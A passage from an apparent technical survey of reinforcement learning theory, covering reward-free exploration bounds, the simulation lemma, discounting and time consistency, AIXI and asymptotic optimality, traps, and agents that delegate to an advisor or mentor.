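Σ (μ′ − μ*)/μ* ≤ 0, and therefore Σ μ′/μ* ≤ SAH.

The second inequality holds because the sum has SAH terms. The inequality implies that no policy can spend much of its time where the exploring policy rarely goes. Maximising the entropy of the visits is a more familiar way to spread them out and gives a similar guarantee, but the sample complexity that Jin and colleagues derive for it grows with S⁵.

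### Where the extra factor of S comes from

Jin and colleagues' lower bound starts from an environment with one unknown state. Each action there leads to one of many final states, with almost equal probabilities. The agent has to estimate these probabilities, and the reward function then assigns any values between 0 and 1 to the final states.

Suppose there are 100 final states and the agent has tried one action 10,000 times. If the reward function was fixed in advance, errors in the 100 estimated probabilities mostly cancel out. The estimate of the action's expected reward is an average of 10,000 observations, with a standard error of at most 0.005. But an adversary who chooses the reward function afterwards can give a reward of 1 to every final state whose probability the agent has overestimated, and 0 to the rest. The errors that count then all have the same sign, and they typically add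 up to about 0.04. To reduce this to 0.005, the agent would need more than 60 times as much data.

In general, with N observations and S states, the error for a fixed reward shrinks like 1/√N, and the error for the worst reward shrinks like √(S/N). The full proof needs more care because an error matters only if it makes the agent choose the wrong action. Jin and colleagues use information theory to show that an agent that does well on enough different rewards must have learned the transition probabilities.

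They then place about S such states at the ends of a branching tree. The agent must learn about each one separately, which gives S²A/ε². If the final states give a reward on every remaining step, any error counts about H times, which multiplies this by H². Ridel and Cohen obtain another factor of H by letting the agent wait at the root of the tree, with different transition probabilities at each step. A reward function can then require the agent to leave at one particular step, so the agent has to know the probabilities at every step.

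The factor disappears if the reward comes from a small set fixed before exploration, a setting Ridel and Cohen call reward-agnostic exploration. The agent still sees no rewards while it explores, but its data need to be good enough only for the rewards in the set. The probability of a large error for any one reward falls exponentially with the amount of data, so covering M rewards adds an amount of data proportional only to log M. In the example, a 99% guarantee by this method takes 2.3 times as many observations for 1,000 rewards as for one. Covering all 2¹⁰⁰ ways of assigning 0 or 1 to the final states takes 14 times as many as covering one, because log 2^S grows in proportion to S.

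In theory, reward-agnostic exploration therefore needs about as many episodes as learning with a known reward, SAH³/ε². In practice, this may hold only when ε is very small, because the bounds contain a second term. For 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the second term in an earlier result by Li and colleagues dominates unless ε is below about 2 × 10⁻¹², ignoring constants and logarithms. Ridel and Cohen raise this threshold to 0.0005. Their second term is S²AH⁴/ε, so when ε is above 1/H, or 0.05 here, their guarantee for a small set of rewards is no better than Ménard and colleagues' guarantee for all rewards.

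### Linear processes

A table of transition probabilities is useless if the environment has too many states to visit. A common alternative is a linear MDP, in which a known list of d features, φ(s, a), describes each state and action. The transition probabilities are

T(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′),

where the agent has to learn the d numbers in μ(s′), and the reward is also linear in the features. What the agent learns about one state then applies to others with similar features, even if it never visits them.

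Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, gave an algorithm that needs about d³H⁶/ε² episodes, however many states there are. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, reduced this to d²H⁵/ε². They also proved that an agent that knows the reward needs at least d²H²/ε² episodes in the worst case. Both bounds grow as d², so not knowing the reward adds no extra factor like S.

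Learning to pursue a single goal can be as hard as learning to pursue all of them. In Wagenmaker and colleagues' lower bound, each action is a direction φ in d-dimensional space, and it succeeds with probability 1/2 + θ·φ for an unknown vector θ. The best action points in the same direction as θ, so the agent has to learn all d components of θ even to pursue one known goal. In an ordinary tabular environment, by contrast, an agent that knows the reward can neglect many of the transition probabilities.

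"No harder" therefore applies to the worst linear environment, and knowing the reward may still help in others. In ordinary finite MDPs, which are linear MDPs with d = SA, knowing the reward saves a factor of S. The two bounds also have different powers of H, but Wagenmaker and colleagues believe that better proofs would make them match.

The result also depends on which quantity is linear. Wang and colleagues consider a weaker assumption, that only the value of each action under the optimal policy is linear in the features. Reward-free exploration can then require exponentially many episodes, even in a deterministic environment. If the reward is known in such an environment, a polynomial number is enough. The features have to describe how the environment works, and someone has to supply them before the agent explores it.

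### From a fixed horizon to a discount factor

These bounds use a fixed number of steps H, but they also apply to discounted reward if episodes are long enough. By the earlier cut-off calculation, episodes of H = 917 steps add at most 0.01 to the error when γ = 0.99.

The same data work for any lower γ. Jin and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the step, so their guarantee covers a reward of γᵗR(s) at step t. The agent can learn γ together with the reward after exploration, whereas a forward-backward representation has to be trained for one discount factor. The agent only needs to know an upper bound on γ before it explores.

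However, a high γ requires much more exploration. For the same cut-off error and ε, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes episodes about 14 times longer, from 66 steps to 917, and raises the lower bound of S²AH²/ε² by a factor of about 190.

### The simulation lemma

The discount factor also determines how much damage an inaccurate model can do. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the standard result, the simulation lemma, in work on efficient exploration. Suppose that, for every state and action, the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities of the next states add up to at most η. For example, if the model moves 1% of the probability from one next state to another, η is 0.02. Suppose also that the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1.

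Fix a policy, and let P and P̂ be its transition matrices in the true environment and the model. Its values satisfy V = r + γPV and V̂ = r + γP̂V̂. Subtracting these equations and rearranging gives

V − V̂ = γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂).

The first term on the right is the error from getting one step wrong. Each row of P − P̂ adds up to 0, so subtracting a constant from every entry of V doesn't change this term. The values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so subtracting the midpoint leaves no entry larger than 1/(2(1−γ)) in size. The first term is therefore at most γη/(2(1−γ)). If D is the largest error in the value of any state, the second term is at most γD, because P̂ only takes averages. So

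D ≤ γη/(2(1−γ)) + γD, and therefore D ≤ γη/(2(1−γ)²).

One factor of 1/(1−γ) arises because a mistake can affect all later rewards, and the other because the agent can make a mistake at any step.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this bound counts some errors more than once. It allows the model to misplace another η/2 of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced everything. They show instead that, after t steps, the predicted and true distributions over states still overlap by at least (1−η/2)ᵗ. This leads to

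D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−η/2)),

which is the best possible bound.

| γ | η | Largest possible value | Standard bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 | 9 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 100 | 990 | 90.8 |

A simple example attains the second bound. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1. In the model, it has a probability of η/2 at each step of moving to a state with no reward. This model error has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1−η/2). With η = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 50.

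If the agent uses the model to choose a policy, it can lose up to twice the bound, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one. With η = 0.02, the loss can therefore reach about 1.7 out of 10 at γ = 0.9, and nearly the maximum possible value at γ = 0.99. Most errors do less harm than these worst cases. The lemma also requires the error to be at most η in every state, including those the agent can hardly ever reach, which is why Jin and colleagues need a separate argument about significant states.

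### Planning with a lower discount factor

If a high γ magnifies errors in the model, an agent may do better by planning with a γ lower than the true one. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a single reward of 1 and repeated attempts to enter a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Suppose the attempts never succeed, but the agent's model gives them a probability of 0.001. This could happen if the agent has seen a thousand failures and adds one to every count to avoid estimating any probability as zero.

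The true γ is 0.99. If the agent plans with γ = 0.99, it values the attempts at 9.0 and the single reward at 0.99, so it keeps trying forever and gets nothing because no attempt succeeds. If it plans with γ = 0.9 and the same model, it values the attempts at 0.09 and the single reward at 0.9, so it takes the single reward. But if the probability of success really were 0.001, the lower γ would make the agent give up attempts worth 9.0 for a reward worth 0.99.

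Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain the benefit of a lower γ in terms of overfitting, or mistaking noise in the data for a real pattern. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so errors in the transition probabilities cannot mislead the agent. As γ rises, the choice of policy depends more on the model, including its errors. Jiang and colleagues show that the number of policies the agent is choosing from, which they use as a simple measure of complexity, increases with the planning horizon. They find a similar pattern in experiments with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random noise.

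This is consistent with Turner and colleagues' result that changing γ does not change which policies can be optimal. Their result allows any reward under fixed dynamics, whereas here the reward is fixed and the dynamics are uncertain.

Later papers study when an agent can safely plan over a shorter horizon. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, assume an accurate model, so the only benefit of a lower γ is less computation. They identify properties of the rewards and transitions that limit how much the agent loses by planning over a shorter horizon. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, return to inaccurate models and find that a shorter horizon may be especially useful when the agent cannot fully observe the state.

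The best planning horizon may also vary between states. The method in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) learns how quickly model errors accumulate around each state, and plans further ahead where the model is more reliable. In the paper's experiments, it learned more efficiently than the model-based and model-free methods it was compared with.

A lower planning γ corrects for limited data and does not define what the agent should value. As the model improves, the correction helps less, but the agent still loses by ignoring later rewards. A lower γ also discounts a distant reward that the agent knows how to reach just as heavily as one that exists only in the model.

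### What a general agent must encode

Reward-free exploration produces a model that is good enough for any goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a converse, that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy alone is enough to recover an approximate model of the environment.

The environment is assumed to be finite, with at least two actions and fixed dynamics, and the agent observes the state and can get from any state to any other. The agent is deterministic and receives a goal instead of a reward function. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest one. A subgoal might be to reach a state eventually or to be in a certain state on the next step. There is no discount factor or deadline, so the agent isn't penalized for delay. For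 every goal of depth up to a given n, the agent must succeed with at least 1−δ times the highest possible probability.

Suppose an observer wants to find the probability p that action a in state s leads to s′. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. If the agent's first action is b, at most k of its next 20 tries of a in s must lead to s′. If its first action is c, more than k must do so. When p = 0.3, the probability of at most 5 is 0.42 and the probability of at most 6 is 0.61. An optimal agent therefore starts with c when k is 5 and with b when k is 6. The observer can infer from this switch that p is between about 0.28 and 0.33.

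With more subgoals, the switch gives a more precise estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.075 at depth 100 and 0.0075 at depth 10,000. For a rare transition with p = 0.01, the bound at depth 100 is 0.015, which is larger than p, so the agent may not distinguish the transition from an impossible one. If the agent is competent only at goals about the next step, its policy gives no useful bound on any transition probability.

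*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2. This bound is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between b and c would always have at least half the best chance of success, while revealing nothing about p. The paper also covers environments the agent only partly observes, and shows that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough.

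The goals in these proofs test knowledge of frequencies almost directly, so it is not surprising that an agent needs that knowledge to achieve them. An agent could be good at most everyday tasks and bad at these goals. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only a small number of such goals, and that other sets of tasks would probably work too. They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered model still fell at roughly the predicted rate of 1/√n.

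The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the same information as a table of probabilities, so an agent trained without an explicit model must still learn the dynamics to achieve all these goals. It does not show that the agent uses a model to plan, or that its internal workings contain anything resembling such a table.

### Restarts and irreversible moves

Jin and colleagues' agent tries to reach every state, including harmful ones. In Pac-Man, its policy cover would include policies for reaching "game over" at each possible step. The agent would lose only the rest of the episode, because the game then restarts. A robot that learned about a staircase by falling down it might be too damaged to start another episode.

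Without restarts, an agent may not be able to learn the dynamics from any amount of data. In the two-room environment, an agent that goes left can explore the left room for a million steps without learning whether it could have stayed in R₂. Richens and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the agent can always return to any state. In an environment with traps, which the agent can never leave to recover lost value, even a perfect model may come too late. For example, if the reward turns out to be at R₂, an agent that has already gone left cannot collect it.

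## What counts as optimal while the environment is still being learned

An agent that does not know the dynamics cannot simply follow the optimal policy, because the best policy for one possible environment may do badly in another. An agent with a single, unbroken life sees a reward at every step, so it has a goal from the start, but it does not know how its actions lead to observations and rewards. Unlike the agents in reward-free exploration, it forgoes reward whenever an experiment fails.

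Suppose the agent chooses at each step between two slot-machine arms. The known arm always pays 0.5. The unknown arm pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, so one try reveals which. The table compares three policies at γ = 0.9. Values are multiplied by 1−γ so that they lie between 0 and 1. A policy's shortfall is the difference between its value and that of the best policy for the same environment.

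| Policy | Value if the unknown arm pays 1 | Value if it pays 0 | Average if the chance of 1 is 5% | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never try the unknown arm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try it once, then keep the better arm | 1 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Always play the unknown arm | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

No policy is best in both environments. An agent that maximises the average never tries the unknown arm, while an agent that minimises the largest shortfall tries it once. Either policy could reasonably be called optimal.

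### Bayes-optimal policies

A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior, which gives each possible environment ν a probability w(ν), and follows the policy π with the highest average value

Σ w(ν) V(π, ν).

The policy depends on the whole history, because each observation changes the agent's beliefs. It needs no separate rule for exploring. The agent experiments whenever it expects to gain more than it loses by doing so.

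In the example, let q be the prior probability that the unknown arm pays 1. If it does, trying it gains 0.5 on this step and on every later one. If it doesn't, the agent loses 0.5 once. Trying is therefore worthwhile only if

q · 0.5/(1−γ) ≥ (1−q) · 0.5, that is, if q ≥ (1−γ)/(2−γ).

The threshold for q is about 0.091 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0099 at γ = 0.99. Equivalently, the odds q/(1−q) must be at least 1 − γ, the reciprocal of the effective horizon.

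If q is below the threshold, the agent plays the known arm. It learns nothing about the other arm by doing so, so q stays the same and the agent never explores. For any fixed γ below 1, some prior prevents exploration in this way, even if the unknown arm would have paid 1 every time. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, notes the same problem in bandits, the general class of such slot-machine problems, where a Bayes-optimal agent can get stuck on the worse arm at any γ below 1.

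A Bayes-optimal agent may also explore for a while and then stop. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes a choice between an action that always gives a reward of 1/2 and one that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The prior assigns a probability of 1/2 to this step never coming, and otherwise favours early steps. At γ = 0.9, testing the second action immediately is worth about 0.59 on the normalised scale, compared with 0.5 for never testing it. But if the agent tests it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give 1 drops to 1/103. Another test is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tests it again, even if the reward changes to 1 at step 5,000.

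The most general agent of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its prior covers every environment that a computer program can simulate, including those with hidden states, irreversible moves and rules that change over time. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long has a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so simpler environments start out more probable. AIXI is a theoretical standard, since no program can compute its actions exactly. Leike and Hutter point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly but can remain wrong about actions it doesn't take.

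### Regret and traps

Regret is how much worse an agent does than it could have done if it had known the environment from the start. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines it as the normalised value of the best policy for the environment minus the normalised value of the agent's policy, both measured from the first step. One can then ask whether regret tends to 0 in every environment under consideration as γ tends to 1. With the two arms, the policy of trying the unknown arm once has a regret of at most 0.5(1−γ), which tends to 0. The policy of never trying it has a regret of 0.5 at every γ if the unknown arm is the better one. Regret does not depend on a prior, so it is no lower for an agent that had good reasons for a wrong belief.

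A trap makes low regret impossible. In Kosoy's example, the agent gets a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it enters a state it cannot leave, where every reward is 0. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. Before its first move, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in. If it starts with a with probability p, it falls into the trap with probability 1−p in one environment and p in the other. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so the agent's regret in that environment is at least γ/2, however patient it is.

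According to Kosoy, theorists usually avoid this in one of two ways. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the environment after each one or judge each episode only by what was still possible when it began. Under the last approach, an agent stuck in a trap accumulates no further regret. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for low regret in this sense eventually enter every trap they encounter, which is unacceptable for an agent that controls a spacecraft or performs surgery.

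### Asymptotic optimality

A weaker requirement is that the agent should eventually act as well as possible from wherever it then is. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions. Let V*(t) be the best value available after the agent's history up to step t, and V(t) the value of the agent's own policy after the same history. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

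V*(t) − V(t) → 0

in every environment in some class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of these gaps over all steps so far tends to 0. In environments that involve chance, the condition has to hold with probability 1.

The weak version allows an agent to keep making mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps on which it makes them goes to 0. Suppose the unknown arm yields 0 and the agent still plays it at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. At γ = 0.9, the gap is at least 0.05 at each of these steps, so the average gap converges to 0 even though the gap itself does not.

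Both versions compare the agent's performance with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal because nothing it could do would help. An agent that always takes action a is strongly asymptotically optimal in both of Kosoy's environments, although in one of them it loses everything on its first move. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is unavoidable for learning agents in environments with irreversible moves.

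AIXI does not meet even this standard. Hutter had conjectured that it was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some of them. Agents that do meet the standard explore more than their expected reward justifies. The Thompson sampling agent, for example, repeatedly draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. BayesExp explores whenever the amount it expects to learn exceeds a slowly falling threshold.

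### Letting the horizon grow with age

A Bayes-optimal agent can neglect the unknown arm for ever because its effective horizon never changes. Hutter therefore studies general discount functions, which give the reward at step k of the agent's life a weight γₖ that need not be a power of a constant. If Γₖ = γₖ + γₖ₊₁ + … is the remaining weight, the normalised value from step k is

V = (1/Γₖ) · (γₖrₖ + γₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + …).

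Hutter measures the horizon by the number of steps until the remaining discount weight has halved. For geometric discounting, where γₖ = γᵏ, the horizon is about 7 steps at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99, whatever the agent's age. With quadratic weights, γₖ = 1/(k(k+1)), the remaining weight is 1/k, so the horizon is k steps, equal to the agent's age. Hutter finds this appealing because it doesn't require choosing a time scale in advance, and suggests that people plan in a similar way.

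A growing horizon changes the optimal policy for the two arms. At step k, trying the unknown arm loses γₖ/2 if it pays 0 and gains Γₖ/2 if it pays 1. Trying is better than never trying if the odds q/(1−q) are above γₖ/Γₖ, which is 1/(k+1) for quadratic weights. This threshold falls towards 0, so any agent with q above 0 eventually explores. With q = 0.01, the agent does best to wait until step 196, because the possible loss shrinks faster with k than the possible gain. At γ = 0.9, an agent with the same beliefs never tries.

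Hutter's main theorem is that if the discounted value from step k and the average reward over the first k steps both approach limits as k grows, those limits are equal. This holds for any sequence of rewards and any discount function whose weights never increase and have a finite sum.

However, either limit can fail to exist. If the rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the average converges to 1/2, but the discounted value at γ = 0.9 keeps switching between 0.53 and 0.47. If the rewards are one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, the average still converges to 1/2, but the geometrically discounted value swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the runs eventually become much longer than the horizon. With quadratic weights, the discounted value converges to 1/2. If each run is twice as long as the last, the average oscillates between 1/3 and 2/3. The boundary case is a horizon that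 grows in proportion to the agent's age, for which the average has a limit exactly when the discounted value does.

### Time consistency

With a different discount function, the agent may not stick to its plans. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow. A person with these preferences plans to wait for the $110, but 30 days later takes the $100.

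Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let the agent use a different set of weights at each step. They prove that its plans are consistent in every environment if and only if, at each step, its weights for the remaining steps are the original ones multiplied by the same constant. This scaling doesn't affect which plan is best. If the ratio between two future weights changes from one step to another, some pair of rewards at those two times will make the agent change its mind.

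Quadratic weights pass this test if they depend on the agent's age, because at step 50 the agent still uses the weights it had at step 1. If the weights depend only on the delay from the present, geometric discounting is the only consistent choice, a result that goes back to Robert Strotz in the 1950s. Moving forward one step must then multiply every weight by the same constant, so the weights are powers of γ.

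Inconsistency can greatly reduce the reward an agent collects. Suppose an agent can take a single reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 one step later, 3/4 a step after that, and so on. If it looks only at the current step and the next, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it never takes anything. An agent with γ = 0.9 plans to take the 3/4, and does. But Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss is small if the weights change only slightly between steps, so rounding errors in γ are not a serious problem.

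### An unknown chance of ending

In economics, a common explanation for such reversals is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay of t has a weight of 1/(1+κt) for some constant κ. One can derive these weights by treating γ as the chance that the process survives each step. Suppose the agent does not know γ and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability that the process continues for t steps is then

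∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(t+1),

which is hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1.

This agent need not be inconsistent. If the process has already lasted k steps, high values of γ have become more likely. By Bayes' rule, the density of γ is now (k+1)γᵏ, so the probability of n further steps is

∫₀¹ (k+1)γᵏ⁺ⁿ dγ = (k+1)/(k+n+1).

In terms of the total number of steps t = k+n, this weight is (k+1)/(t+1), the original weight multiplied by the constant k+1. It meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition, so an agent that updates on its own survival keeps to its plans, unlike an agent that goes back to 1/(n+1) at every step.

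For example, suppose the agent can choose between a reward of 1 at step 10 and a reward of 1.5 at step 11. At the start, the weights are 1/11 and 1/12, so the later reward is worth 0.125 and the earlier one 0.091. At step 10, an agent that restarts the curve gives the next step a weight of 1/2, so it values the later reward at 0.75 and takes the 1. An agent that has updated gives the next step a weight of 11/12, so it values the later reward at 1.375 and waits. Hyperbolic weights at a single moment are therefore not evidence of inconsistency, which also depends on how the weights change over time.

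The weights 1/(t+1) have an infinite sum because the uniform prior puts enough probability on values of γ near 1 to make the expected lifetime infinite. A slightly more pessimistic prior, with density 2(1−γ), makes the sum finite. The probability of surviving t steps is then 2/((t+1)(t+2)), which gives Hutter's quadratic weights, apart from the factor of 2 and the numbering of the steps. The horizon then grows with age because a long life so far is evidence of a low chance of ending at each step.

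### Discount functions that allow asymptotic optimality

A growing horizon helps with the two arms, but it makes weak asymptotic optimality impossible in a large enough class of environments. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter prove that with quadratic weights, no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment.

Their proof uses an environment in which "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4. A second environment gives the same rewards until the agent has chosen "down" at every step from some time t to time 2t, after which "down" always gives 1. To check whether it is in the second environment, the agent has to choose "down" for as many steps as it has already taken. If it keeps making such checks, its average shortfall in the first environment never goes to 0. If it makes only finitely many, t can be set after the last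 of them, and the agent's value in that second environment stays at least 1/8 below the best possible.

Under geometric discounting, such a discovery does not count if the check takes much longer than the effective horizon. The agent only needs to make checks that eventually exceed any fixed length, and these can take up a vanishing share of its time. Lattimore and Hutter's agent acts as if it were in the first environment on a fixed list that fits everything it has seen. At step t, it also starts, with probability 1/t, a burst of about log t random actions. They prove that this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) states a similar limit on its results about a universal agent, which extend to other discount functions only if these decay faster than a geometric sequence. Asymptotic optimality is thus easier for a short-sighted agent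 to achieve partly because the standard is less demanding for such an agent.

No deterministic program can meet even the weak standard, because some computable environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent does something other than what the program would do. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class if the discount function is computable. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless describe an agent called Inq that is strongly asymptotically optimal under geometric discounting, even in environments that involve chance. This appears to be possible because Inq randomises. A deterministic agent has a large gap at any step where it gives up a lot of reward to make a check, whereas an agent that makes the same check with a small probability has only a small expected gap. If this probability falls slowly enough, the agent still makes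 infinitely many checks.

### Priors that fix the agent's behaviour

A Bayes-optimal agent has no comparable obligation to explore, so its behaviour depends heavily on its prior. Leike and Hutter show how far this goes by constructing a "dogmatic" prior for any computable policy π:

1. Start with AIXI's ordinary prior, and add an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, all later rewards are 0.
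2. Give the new environment 1/ε times as much weight as the ordinary prior, where ε is small.
3. As long as the agent follows π, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so the evidence never changes their relative weights.
4. Deviating is worth at most ε/(1+ε), because it leads to a reward of 0 for ever unless the ordinary prior is right. The agent therefore follows π whenever it expects π to give a value above ε.

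With ε = 0.01, the agent follows π unless it expects π to earn less than 1% of the maximum reward. The policy π can be very poor. In Leike and Hutter's example of predicting a sequence of bits, AIXI can end up right only a third of the time, while random guesses would be right half the time. If AIXI cares only about the current step, the threat doesn't affect its choices, and it predicts well.

The new prior still gives a positive probability to every computable environment, so it does not rule out the true one. It corresponds to choosing a different universal Turing machine, the abstract computer used to measure program length. In pure prediction, changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors, because the predictor receives the same data whatever it predicts. But an agent that always follows π never gets the data that would correct it.

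Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a machine is unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one. Requiring the machine to be able to imitate an ordinary computer with a short program excludes little, since about 7 bits are enough when ε is 0.01. Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference" prior, under which every policy is optimal for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that prevents AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from acting at all.

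Pareto optimality is a standard that needs no prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is, if the class contains all computable environments. For any two policies that behave differently, some environment gives a reward of 1 for ever to an agent that acts like the first policy at the point where they differ, and 0 for ever to one that acts like the second. For instance, with only the two possible arms, trying the unknown arm again after it has given 0 is a waste. But if the class also includes an environment in which the second try gives 1 for ever after, the policy that tries again becomes Pareto optimal.

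Leike and Hutter's results leave AIXI with no optimality property that is both non-trivial and independent of the prior, at least in the class of all computable environments. In a narrower class, the prior may matter much less. They cite Hutter's result that, if the effective horizon grows without limit, the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in ergodic MDPs, where the agent can always get from any state to any other.

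### Exploring until something breaks

Asymptotically optimal agents have the opposite problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent has jumped off a ledge n times without benefit. An environment in which jump n+1 leads to maximal reward forever is computable and fits all the evidence so far, and an agent that never jumps again would not be optimal there. The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to approach the maximum value, since an agent already getting that value would have no reason to try anything else.

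If one of these actions destroys the agent with probability at least ε on each attempt, the agent survives n attempts with probability at most (1−ε)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows. So, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or eventually has no more opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it became unable to destroy itself. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

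Agents with low regret in trap-free environments were already known to fall into traps in environments that have them. It is more surprising that asymptotically optimal agents do too, because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement. An agent can meet it regardless of its past mistakes.

The theorem gives no estimate of how long destruction takes, and incapacitation need not be a disaster. An agent in a well-protected environment may never have had the chance to destroy itself. The result also depends on the agent treating every computable environment as possible. Someone who is sure that the laws of gravity will not change tomorrow has no reason to test them by jumping off a roof. But this certainty cannot come from the agent's own experiments, and if it is wrong, the agent may miss something valuable forever. AIXI accepts that risk and stops exploring, which Cohen and colleagues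 consider reasonable given their theorem.

### Asking an advisor

Kosoy addresses traps by letting the agent delegate to an advisor. At any step, the agent can either act itself or let the advisor act and observe the advisor's action. In the example with two mirrored environments, delegating once is enough, because an advisor who knows the safe action reveals it by taking it.

The general result covers a finite number N of possible MDPs, each paired with a hypothesis about how the advisor behaves. The advisor must never take an action that lowers the value achievable in the long run, and must take a Blackwell-optimal action with at least some small probability. It need not be good at the task, and an advisor who acts at random qualifies if no action is dangerous.

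The agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a limited number of steps. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe under all of them and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

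Kosoy proves that the agent's regret is at most of the order of (1−γ)^(1/4), so it tends to 0 as γ tends to 1 despite the traps. The number of delegations grows only like (1−γ)^(−1/4), so a ten-thousandfold increase in the effective horizon multiplies it by ten. The guarantee is weak at ordinary discount factors because the bound on regret also contains a factor of N^(3/2). With ten hypotheses, and ignoring the other constants, the bound falls below 1, the largest regret possible, only when the effective horizon exceeds a million steps. Actual regret may be much lower. The agent must also know γ in advance, because its thresholds depend on it, and γ must be high enough for the Blackwell-optimal actions to be the optimal ones under every hypothesis.

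Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, works in all computable environments. It leaves all exploration to a mentor and otherwise maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. Because its prior contains finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of deferring tends to 0. If the effective horizon is bounded, Mentee's value in the long run is at least as high as the mentor's from the same position.

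Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Only Mentee benefited from the mentor's knowledge of the traps, so the experiment shows the value of that knowledge rather than a better way to explore without it.

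Mentee's guarantee also shares a weakness with asymptotic optimality, because it compares Mentee with the mentor from wherever Mentee is. If Mentee enters a trap while acting on its own mistaken beliefs, the mentor could do no better from there, and the guarantee still holds. Cohen and colleagues accept that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and only if the mentor is safe. Kosoy's bound counts such a mistake because it measures regret from the first step, but it requires the true environment to be on a finite list.

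## Agents that act with no external reward at all

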